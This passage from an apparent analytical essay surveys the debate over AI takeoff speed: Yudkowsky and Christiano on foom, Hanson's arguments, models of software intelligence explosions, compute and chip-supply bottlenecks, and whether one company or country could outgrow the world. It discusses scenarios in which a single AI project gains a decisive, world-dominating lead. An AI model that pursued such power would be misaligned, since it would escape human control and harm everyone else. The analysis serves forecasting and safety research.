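| One project wins | No | Yes, and it must keep its advantage from leaking |

To run away on its own, a project must therefore be able to improve without outside ideas, and to stay ahead it must also keep its own ideas from getting out. It could do the second without the first by reading everything that others publish and publishing nothing itself, but secrecy would then protect only its own contribution. If nine-tenths of its improvements come from public research, its rivals can use that research too, and its lead will grow slowly unless its private tenth is exceptionally valuable.

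### Christiano's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

The AI researcher Paul Christiano later became the leading defender of a more gradual takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* collects the main exchanges. Christiano argued that mediocre self-improving AI would come before excellent self-improving AI and would already speed up research, and that slightly worse AI would have sped it up a little less before that. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one-third.

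If Christiano is right, the acceleration starts earlier and in more places than it would in a foom from one small project. By the time one laboratory had an excellent self-improver, others would already have decent ones and would have been growing with their help. In 2022 Christiano expected that when AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other work. He expected the strongest systems to come from large laboratories, and he gave very low odds to a takeoff that lasted only weeks or came from a small team.

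Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work that smoothly, since a nuclear pile with a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with 1.001. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission emerged late, and without them the factor would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out. If the other, prompt neutrons alone had brought the factor to 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Yudkowsky accepted that mediocre self-improvers would come first, but he thought they might come only a month, or even an hour, earlier.

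How much this helps him depends on the generation time. A hundred rounds of improvement at 0.999 shrink an initial gain to 90% of its size, while a hundred rounds at 1.001 enlarge it to 110%. After 10,000 rounds, the first gain has almost vanished and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. A pile goes through roughly that many neutron generations in a second. An AI project would take more than 190 years at a week per round, or 14 months at an hour per round. A narrow gap around the threshold therefore produces a sudden foom only if the rounds are extremely short.

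Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also doubted the comparison with neutrons. An AI that keeps what it has learned doesn't lose ideas the way a pile loses neutrons, so he thought the question was how quickly the next breakthrough comes. Research also combines human and AI labor. AI should be able to make breakthroughs with a little human help before it can make them with none, much as interns do a large part of a laboratory's work but still need the professor for the hardest problems. He found Christiano's gradual curve more plausible. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also leaned that way, giving Christiano's claim about world output a 69% chance, though that figure fell by about 4% after the debate.

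Christiano also pointed out that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at them could go unused for a long time. AI companies search hard for changes that make their products more useful, so they should leave fewer such gains unused. Yudkowsky agreed that deliberate work on general ability would change the shape of progress, but he denied that this made a gradual path the default. Christiano's argument is stronger where many companies are already exploring the right approach, but a small project could still surprise them with one they had all neglected.

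### What Yudkowsky has revised

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games and became stronger than its predecessors. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than humans. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that sudden gains don't require self-improvement, since human engineers had produced them by improving and simplifying the design. He said he would have bet against such rapid progress and lost. Christiano responded to examples like this by arguing that too few people had been working on the problem to fill in the intermediate steps.

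Yudkowsky went further in 2021, writing that deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, had scaled and generalized "much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He still felt sure that a system well above von Neumann's level would improve itself explosively. He was less certain about less capable systems, but thought that one somewhat below von Neumann's level might do so too.

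His colleague Nate Soares made a more explicit concession in 2022. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had failed to keep the threshold for self-improvement separate from other thresholds, such as the one humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. He also noted that self-improvement is easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge, opaque neural network, and that self-improvement might not matter until after the most dangerous period. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares warn against any company or group building superintelligence with methods like today's. Their illustrative story begins with a model at a large AI company.

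These revisions keep the sudden jump but weaken its link to a small, closed project. If a system can leap ahead because researchers trained a larger network, its own ideas need not have caused the leap, and the researchers may have used methods that the whole field developed. The project's chip budget then matters more than in the 2008 scenario, in which a midsize cluster might have been enough.

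## The view that a leading AI company is enough

A leading AI company already has the kind of computing power that a small project would have to obtain. It uses its chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers. If its AI could do all the work of its researchers, the same chips could run a staff of AI researchers much larger than any human staff a company could hire. Better algorithms would then let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, run the existing ones faster, or train a more capable model.

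If this loop keeps speeding up, it becomes a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone drive the acceleration on a roughly fixed stock of chips. As in Jones's equation with AI labour, this requires returns to research above 1, whatever the project's size, but a company's larger research staff could do in months what might take a small project decades.

### Returns to software research

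Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the main case that returns could be high enough in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They drew on work by the research institute Epoch AI, which compared growth in a field's research effort with growth in its software efficiency. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Epoch's estimates for other kinds of software ranged from slightly below 1 for a chess program to well above 1.

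People did nearly all of that research, so the loop was not yet closed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson's work among studies in which algorithmic progress would not keep accelerating on its own without further feedback loops. This is consistent with returns of 1.4, because high returns lead to an explosion only if better software also supplies more researchers, and better image recognition doesn't do that.

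The record is also a poor match for a company with fixed chips, because researchers had more computing power every year. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to correct for this and other differences in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They started from the figure for image recognition and adjusted it in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | Returns to research afterwards |
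|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, each with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns decline as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

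The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI found a doubling every 16 months, but it measured only the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which leaves out discoveries that help only on larger machines.

The two cuts that lower the figure from 4 to 1.7 both follow from holding the company's hardware fixed. They show roughly how much the figure falls when the system includes only software, and they wouldn't apply to a system that kept adding chips. The final figure is close enough to 1 that a modest change to any one adjustment could reverse the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden allowed for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of that range lies above 1, so their estimate only slightly favors an explosion.

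### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden then asked how much progress such a company would make. Besides returns to research, their model depends on the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves once AI has taken over the research, and on how far software can improve before reaching its limits. They put the speed-up between 2 and 32 times and the remaining room for improvement between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. They sampled values from these ranges many times and estimated a probability of about 60% that the company would make more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about 20% that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

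The initial speed-up matters as much as the threshold. Suppose that human researchers double software efficiency every eight months, and that AI researchers take one month for their first doubling. If returns are 1.2 and nobody duplicates work, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, so ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take a little over six months. If returns are only 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so progress slows from the start. The company still achieves five and a half doublings in its first year, which would have taken human researchers more than three and a half years.

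So a company could gain years on its rivals without an explosion in the mathematical sense. The advance would be sudden but would slow down while still far from the most extreme outcomes.

The 20% is the weaker of the two estimates, because how far the process could go is much less certain. Davidson said in a discussion of the paper that he had interviewed people about how far efficiency might improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the answers. He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than his simulations allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more probable.

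### Research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on the quality of research decisions. The project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had earlier published the scenario *AI 2027*. Its model divides research into coding and "research taste", the ability to set directions, choose experiments and learn from their results.

AI takes over the coding first. Experiments then get written faster, but the project can still run only as many as its chips allow, so further improvements in coding matter less and less. Next, AI's research taste comes to match that of the best human researcher. AI can then do the whole job, and the last stage runs from there to superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI that is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median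 professional.

The fastest takeoffs in the model usually come from a "taste-only singularity". In this case, better taste alone makes each doubling of the speed of research arrive sooner than the last, with no new chips and no better coding. To judge whether this would happen, the group combined three estimates:

- how much more value the best researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher does
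- how quickly AI's taste improves, based on how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures
- how quickly new ideas become harder to find

With the median settings, taste alone is not enough, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, each doubling takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last, a ratio that was the median assumption behind *AI 2027*. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about ten months at a ratio of 0.7 and six and a half years at a ratio of 1.2.

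The full model is less all-or-nothing than this because it lets the project's compute grow. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. His own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model omits the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Much of that increase therefore depends on a system larger than an AI company. The one-year figure is closer to the chance that a company could do it alone, though it also depends on the company's growing stock of chips.

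Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and expected little new evidence about takeoff within a year. He thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of specific parameters. The differences between groups support his view. Davidson and Houlden convert every gain into an equivalent number of extra workers, while the AI Futures Project considers the quality of research decisions a more natural measure.

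The project's latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), appeared in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead moved their expected dates slightly earlier and said they were somewhat more confident in them. The original model forecast automated coding from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The revision adds forecasts based on revenue and uplift (how much AI speeds up the people who use it). These additions are more useful for estimating when a takeoff would start than how fast it would go.

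METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a simpler model than the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters instead of 33. It leaves out the full automation of coding and the superhuman taste that produce the fastest takeoffs. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300 to 3,000 times. This makes very large gains plausible under cautious assumptions. But the simulations assume that compute keeps growing at current rates, so they do not show whether a company could achieve those gains on the chips it already has.

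### Why training runs need not stop the process

A better algorithm may help little until the company trains a new model with it, and a large training run can take three months or more. If every round of improvement takes at least that long, the company can complete only about four rounds a year. Ord shows that if each round takes a fixed amount of time, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain in each round.

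Eth and Davidson answered that efficiency gains shorten training too. If an algorithm makes training four times as efficient, the company can train a model of the same quality in a quarter of the time. Or it can split the gain, using twice as much effective compute and finishing in half the time. If the first run takes three months and every round brings another fourfold gain, the runs last 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on. An endless series would fit into six months.

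Any efficiency the company uses to shorten training runs can't also go into a more capable model. Its researchers must also find each fourfold gain in half the time they had for the last one. And the run lengths soon become unrealistic. After ten halvings, a three-month run would last about two hours, but training consists of many steps that must happen in order, and the company would still need to test the result. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the generation time can't get any shorter.

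A foom could be over before then. Four three-month rounds, each with a tenfold gain, would improve the software ten-thousandfold in a year, even if the rounds never got shorter. The company can also improve a model between large runs by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to operate. Training time is therefore much stronger evidence against a foom lasting hours than against one lasting many months, unless most of the gains come from changes that need no new training run.

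### What the company takes from outside

Even with an AI research staff, the company would buy its chips and electricity from others. Both are goods, and a software intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the new ideas in next year's chips, because the company can keep using the chips it has.

Besides goods and ideas, the company needs revenue to pay for the goods. It might be able to fund an explosion lasting a few months with money it already has, but a slower one would depend on customers and investors throughout.

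User data is harder to classify. A record of which answers people preferred contains no invention, but a programmer who corrects the AI's code may supply a solution the company didn't have. Kokotajlo suggested that AI might make up for learning inefficiently from data by learning from all of its deployed copies at once. A company that relied on this would need customers to keep giving its AI new problems. Lifland thought that a shortage of data could slow things down a little, especially where AI can't easily generate reliable data. Cunningham and colleagues also list data as a possible bottleneck, but cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets AI learn more from existing data.

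Companies import ideas most clearly through published research. AI companies use methods from universities and from one another, and no leading company today is close to innovation-closed. But automated research could quickly change how much a company relies on outside ideas. Suppose a company gets half of its useful ideas from outside and then multiplies its own output by ten. If the rest of the world continues as before, the outside share falls to one-eleventh. If rivals automate their research at the same time and keep publishing, the share stays at half.

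A company could therefore become innovation-closed during its takeoff even if it had depended heavily on others beforehand. It would not need to make its own chips or electricity, though a supplier could still stop it by cutting off its power.

### When researchers have to wait for experiments

The main objection to this view is that AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. A company that ran a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips would have no more compute for testing their ideas. If researchers and experiments are strong complements, so that neither is much use without the other, most of the added researchers would contribute little.

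Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weight on researchers L and experiment compute E, research output is

Y = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½E<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is below 1 and E stays fixed, output has a ceiling of 2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup> times its starting level, however many researchers there are. For a few values of σ, the formula gives the following:

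| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research output with 100 times the researchers | Ceiling with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 512 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

Values of 0.8 and 0.9 for σ give fairly similar results for a hundredfold increase in researchers, but their ceilings differ by a factor of 32. Past data can hardly show how research would respond to such an increase in researchers or compute alone, because the two grew together. Whitfill and Wu's 2025 estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, depending on how they define the compute that an experiment needs.

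The ceiling can also stop an explosion long before output gets near it. As researchers become plentiful relative to experiments, adding more of them helps less, so the feedback loop weakens. If σ is 0.8 and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.4, progress stops accelerating once the AI workforce has grown about fivefold. If β is 0.25, progress accelerates until the workforce is 81 times its starting size. In both cases the company gets a burst of progress, then needs more chips to accelerate further.

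One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Researchers can test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one, and more efficient training lets them run more tests on the same chips. If the compute needed for a useful experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the number of experiments can grow in proportion to the number of researchers, and there is no ceiling. This argument is weaker for ideas that show their value only in the largest models. With a fixed number of chips, the number of experiments that use as much compute as the largest training run doesn't grow.

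Davidson and Houlden pointed out that the number of full-scale tests hasn't grown much in the past either, because companies used their additional chips to make their largest models larger. Software still improved, which is some evidence that progress doesn't require a growing number of these tests. But the tests kept getting larger, and that can't continue on a fixed stock of chips.

Better taste would get more from each experiment, which is why the AI Futures Project expects taste to drive the fastest takeoffs after coding has stopped helping much. But if one experiment in twenty currently produces a useful result, a researcher who always chose correctly could get only twenty times as many useful results from the same number of experiments of the same kinds. To go further, the AI would have to design experiments that reveal more than today's successful ones do.

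The company could also waste less compute. AI researchers might catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and extract more information from the results. These savings are probably real, but they can be made only once. If half of the compute currently goes to runs that produce no useful information, eliminating all of those runs would double the number of useful experiments.

Lifland added that a company with an enormous supply of AI labour could move into research that needs more thinking and less compute. Skilled researchers are scarce today, so they may have neglected approaches that take years of careful reasoning but few experiments. The formula with a fixed σ leaves out this shift. How much it would help depends on whether such approaches exist and are good enough to replace the methods AI companies already use.

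## The view that chips, factories or a whole country must be inside the system

If approaches that need more thinking and fewer chips turn out to be rare, an AI company gets a burst of progress and then has to wait for hardware. People who take a middle position on size expect this, and think a lasting explosion needs chip design, chip manufacture and perhaps a whole industrial economy inside the loop. More generally, Ord argues that some feedback loops in AI research take decades and others are extremely short, but the very short ones would probably run out of gains quickly if nothing else improved, because they cover only a tiny part of the work that makes AI research better.

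### Software, chips and full industry

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought distinguished three kinds of intelligence explosion in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Each kind adds a feedback loop to the one before:

| Kind of explosion | What AI improves | What the system must contain | Delay in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | An AI company and its existing chips | Shortest: training and testing a model |
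| AI technology | Software and chip technology | Also the research done by chip designers, chipmakers and their equipment suppliers | Longer: making and installing new chips |
| Full stack | Software, chip technology and the number of chips | Also factories, robots, power plants and materials | Longest at first: building the plants |

An AI-technology explosion needs the kind of research done by Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The system could still pay outside factories to make its chips. Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues point out, so part of this feedback loop is old. But AI could also increase the supply of chip engineers, which faster chips didn't do before.

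The delay from making new chips may be shorter than it sounds. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that pace, about 70% of the stock is less than a year old. If designers doubled each chip's performance, factories making as many chips as they do today would add computing power equal to the entire present stock in about five months. The new design would first need months of testing and manufacture. So better chips can't drive an explosion that lasts hours or days, but they could contribute to one that lasts many months.

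### How research in one field feeds another

Cunningham and colleagues left separate research sectors for software, hardware and data to future work. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive.

Applying Jones's equation to software and chips together shows the effect. On a fixed number of chips, the size of the AI workforce is proportional to software efficiency times the performance of each chip. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research in both fields doubles software efficiency 0.7 times and chip performance 0.5 times. Progress in either field alone would slow down, because its returns are below 1. Together, the two fields double the workforce 1.2 times, so the acceleration sustains itself.

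Chip research has probably had higher returns than in this example, because they have historically diminished much more slowly than returns in other sectors. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in hardware research does far more to bring on explosive growth than automating a task in the production of final goods. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they count economic feedback towards the threshold.

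If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, explosive growth requires automating 13% of them, and 8% is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

The 13% figure depends on the generous assumption that plentiful AI work in some tasks can make up for scarce human work in others, so that no task only people can do holds back the rest. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but argue that automating further tasks fast enough could overcome them. They also note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the blow-up, so 13% automation would not necessarily lead to a foom. The figure also applies to a whole economy that supplies its own research. A company, or a country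 that imports much of its technology, would need more automation to pass the same threshold.

### Factories that build factories

A full-stack explosion depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated this from the US government's input-output tables, which track what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that AI could do all human cognitive work and control robots well enough to replace human labor, but that production methods stayed as they were in 2017. Using John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand, he found that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the result.

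An economy that can manufacture its workers could grow much faster than today's, partly because it could reinvest far more of its output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in them. Binder calculates that an economy with manufactured workers would double every 20 months if it reinvested half of its output.

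The start would be slower, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. An industrial explosion of this kind would transform the world within a decade or two, but its first years would be too slow to count as a foom.

Binder's economy also needs no new ideas, so it would grow exactly as fast if the rest of the world stopped inventing. But it needs the right goods, which it must make in its own factories or trade for. Physical self-sufficiency therefore matters much more than in a software explosion, where a company can run for months on chips it has already bought.

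With frozen technology, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains why new ideas would shorten it. An economy that can build its own workers can double all of its inputs, which doubles its output. Better technology raises output further, so the next doubling comes sooner. Software on fixed chips accelerates only if returns to research exceed 1, whereas an economy that can copy all of its inputs accelerates with any steady technical progress, at least until it runs short of land or materials. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, likewise argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

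One account divides the industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. In a 2025 essay, Davidson estimated that physical capital, such as robots and factories, would double in about one year just after AI matches human workers. He and MacAskill also discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

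Shortening the economy's doubling time from a year to a week would take remarkable technical progress. Suppose each doubling took 20% less time than the last. After about 18 doublings, or nearly five years, the economy would be doubling weekly and output would be about 260,000 times its initial level. The sunlight reaching Earth carries only about ten thousand times as much energy as people use now. Weekly doublings on Earth would therefore require machines that use far less energy per unit of output, or technical gains much larger than 20% per doubling.

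### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Davidson gave his one-year estimate in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay on whether a country could use this growth to get far ahead of every other country. In one of his examples, the leader's economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which is a 14-year lead at 3% growth a year. If both countries follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival.

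Trade complicates this, because countries that trade extensively grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. He thinks leadership in AI might raise America's share that far. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and a similar eightfold rise in America's output relative to everyone else's would give it about 70%. The precedent is weak, since Britain's rise took four centuries and left it far short of half. An alliance may already be large enough, since by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce slightly more than half of world output.

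Another objection is that no country makes every essential good. Davidson replies that the loss of output from cutting off trade might be brief. If output fell to a third everywhere, a leader with more than half of world output would keep its share, and it would recover quickly if its economy doubled every year or faster. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms. But the leader's share stays the same only if everyone loses the same fraction of output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production while the others lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 50%.

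Davidson found the objection that other countries could copy the leading country's technology the most convincing. Foreign engineers can take apart a new robot or chip, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. The leading country's companies would also have strong commercial reasons to help foreigners. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so those companies could earn far more by having their AI direct production abroad as well as at home. Much of the new industry would then be in other countries.

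To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. Binder mentions that the US government recently put temporary export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, days after its release. That shows some willingness to restrict a valuable product, but keeping a whole range of new technologies at home for years would be far harder. Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop copying.

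Davidson thought a single company much less likely to overtake the rest of the world, mainly because companies own so little of the world's physical capital. If a company acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines and had nine months before its rivals caught up in AI, its capital would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. With a doubling time of one year, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson later found the scenario more plausible, because a company fresh from a software explosion might already have much better robots, but he still leaned against it.

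### The chip supply chain as a test

Chips are the clearest case in which an AI leader depends on others. Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors on innovation networks, has worked with Patrick McKelvey on measuring an "AI economy" by drawing a boundary around all AI-related activity. They count chips and energy as imports from the human economy. Making the chips takes the boundary across several countries:

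| Country | Main strengths in advanced chips | What it needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software and many factory machines | ASML's machines, and much of its advanced manufacturing and memory |
| Taiwan | Advanced manufacturing, led by TSMC | Lithography machines and most designs for AI chips |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | German optics, and the chips themselves |
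| South Korea | Memory and some advanced manufacturing | Lithography machines and most designs for AI chips |
| China | Chip design, older kinds of chips and a huge manufacturing base | The most advanced lithography machines, which export controls keep out |

ASML is the hardest supplier to replace, because no other company sells lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers need for the finest circuits. If the rest of the world stopped inventing but kept selling, the United States would still make progress in AI software and chip design. It would lose most progress in lithography and much of it in manufacturing, unless its AI took over that research. The United States is therefore only partly innovation-closed in chips.

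If the rest of the world also stopped selling, the United States would face a much bigger problem. Davidson imagined it having to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could make more chips. AI might do the research quickly, but ASML's factories contain many years of specialized suppliers' output, and some of its knowledge exists only in its employees' heads. He expected even a company with far superior AI to lose many months trying to replace ASML. If computing power kept growing at its recent pace, rivals who kept the supply chain would multiply theirs by 3.3 for every year the leader spent rebuilding it.

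So no country today is closed in the way a full-stack explosion would require, but an alliance comes much closer. The United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together cover nearly every critical step in making advanced chips, and they could share discoveries without giving them to everyone else. For an explosion that depends on better chips, the smallest nearly closed system is probably a group of countries like this one.

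China's position could improve if physical production became more important than a lead in AI. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments may have a structural advantage in building industry, and consider whether such a government could lose the race to human-level AI but still achieve industrial dominance. China already has much of the manufacturing base this would take. It would still have to buy, copy or replace the lithography machines, or grow its industry with less advanced chips while others pulled ahead in computing power.

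## The view that only the world economy is large enough, and whether a singularity is a global foom

The world economy is the only system larger than an alliance of rich countries with a whole chip industry between them. Hanson has argued since 2008 that nothing smaller could sustain an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to speed up the whole economy together, because he can't see how one project could invent faster than everyone else combined.

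### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson's case began with UberTool, the firm that keeps its self-improving tools to itself. He said that one kind of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can also aid each other in a circle, as when lathes help to make better steam engines and the engines power better lathes. If the circle is short and the aid is strong, all the tools in it improve quickly together, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Storms usually end soon, and in the debate that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. An investor in UberTool has to believe that the firm has found another storm of this kind and can keep all of the improvement within the firm.

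Yudkowsky wanted an even larger innovation, on the scale of animal brains or human brains, and thought farming, which was on Hanson's list, set "too low a standard". He added that he would distrust an UberTool whose people talked about return on investment, since people who believed in such a tool wouldn't act that way.

Engelbart came closer to trying the plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve one another, and he understood in detail what those tools would look like. His team built many of them, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had just missed a few key insights. He thought a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so even traveling through time to see modern software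 wouldn't have helped Engelbart much.

Engelbart's case shows that a long head start in a very general technology doesn't always let a team pull far ahead of its rivals. It's weaker evidence about AI, because his tools sped up only part of an engineer's work and, as Yudkowsky objected, didn't change the engineer's brain.

### A theory of cities, and a blacksmith

Hanson's next thought experiment was a parody, published in 2010 on Overcoming Bias as *Is The City-ularity Near?* He noted that the land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised. People want to be there because of the other people they expect to find. But the layout mostly dates from the days of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works. He then imagined that some very clever people discover a mathematical theory of cities. They design a far better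 city, sell the land for trillions, use the money to improve the theory, and finally build a war machine on the same principles and enslave everyone else.

Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because nobody believes a theory of cities will arrive in a flash of insight. Cities work well when people get many details right, and each change has drawbacks as well as benefits. He thinks minds are similar, with parts that depend on one another so intricately that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole mind at once.

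AIs are easier to experiment on than cities, which supports Yudkowsky's argument. A programmer can copy an AI, change the copy, test it and delete it if the change was a mistake, while a planner can't build a thousand versions of New York and keep the best. A programmer with little understanding of the design can therefore still make progress. But this works only if each test takes little compute, and the largest training runs take a great deal.

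In his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry, waves it about in the town square and orders everyone to bow. The picture is silly because industry needed thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places. Hanson thinks superintelligence is similar, and that one project couldn't invent it.

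### Out-inventing the world

Hanson makes his core argument in that review. He uses "intelligence" to mean an average of ability over many mental tasks. Brains and computers both do such tasks by combining modules, and most software innovation consists of making variants of existing modules that work in slightly different circumstances. A system that is good at nearly everything needs thousands of good modules. To become a much better innovator across the board, it needs much better versions of them, and Hanson thought that creating these was far too much work for a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets.

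Bostrom's single project must nevertheless outgrow the world within weeks or months. If it starts with a millionth of the world's capacity, it needs about 20 doublings to catch up. To do that in three weeks, it must double about once a day. The world economy takes about fifteen years to double, roughly 5,500 times as long.

Hanson asked what could give one small project such an advantage when the rest of the world is already innovating as well as it can. Feedback alone doesn't explain it. Better software makes it easier to write better software, but if this helps the rest of the world nearly as much as the project, both speed up and the project gains little advantage. The project could seal itself off to stop others from building on its work, but then it would have nothing to sell and would lose the revenue that would have helped it grow. If sealing itself off also kept out other people's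 tools and ideas, the project would have to replace the whole world's progress with its own.

Hanson's rule that a project must out-innovate the world to outgrow it holds strictly only for a project that neither takes in outside innovations nor shares its own. A project that uses outside ideas but shares none of its own can get ahead without out-innovating the world, though its lead is limited to what its own ideas add.

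A project could also steal. In his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson allowed that the AI team might become better than the rest of the world at theft, at innovation or at some mixture of the two. He compared the story to the plot of a super-villain comic and listed fifteen reasons to doubt it. Several of them concern where progress comes from:

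- In 60 years of AI research, high-level design had made only a modest difference to performance.
- Progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware.
- Humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may need only a small change in the brain.
- Most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses.

A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support these points much less strongly than he implies, and Muehlhauser agreed. The list is best read as reasons for a low starting estimate.

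One commenter on the 2014 post offered an objection that doesn't depend on AI building more modules. The shipping magnate Malcom McLean used existing ships, lorries and ports, but treated the box as the thing to be shipped instead of the goods in it, and world trade reorganised around the container. An AI might likewise find a new way to use what already exists. Such ideas do occur, but this example supports Hanson's view of who gains from them. The container was valuable because thousands of ports and shippers adopted it, and McLean didn't come to dominate the world economy.

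### One AI and 30,000 researchers

J. Storrs Hall, who writes on nanotechnology and AI, put numbers on a similar argument in *Singularity, part 3*, an essay that the Foresight Institute published in 2009. He estimated that 1% of Americans were scientists or engineers, and that 1% of those worked in fields related to cognitive science. That comes to 30,000 people. He then assumed that their joint efforts improved AI as quickly as Moore's law improved chips. If chips double in performance every 18 months, they improve by about 59% a year, and each person's share is

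0.59 / 30,000 ≈ 0.00002

So an AI as able as one researcher would improve itself by 0.002% a year if it did nothing else, and at that rate would take about 35,000 years to double its ability.

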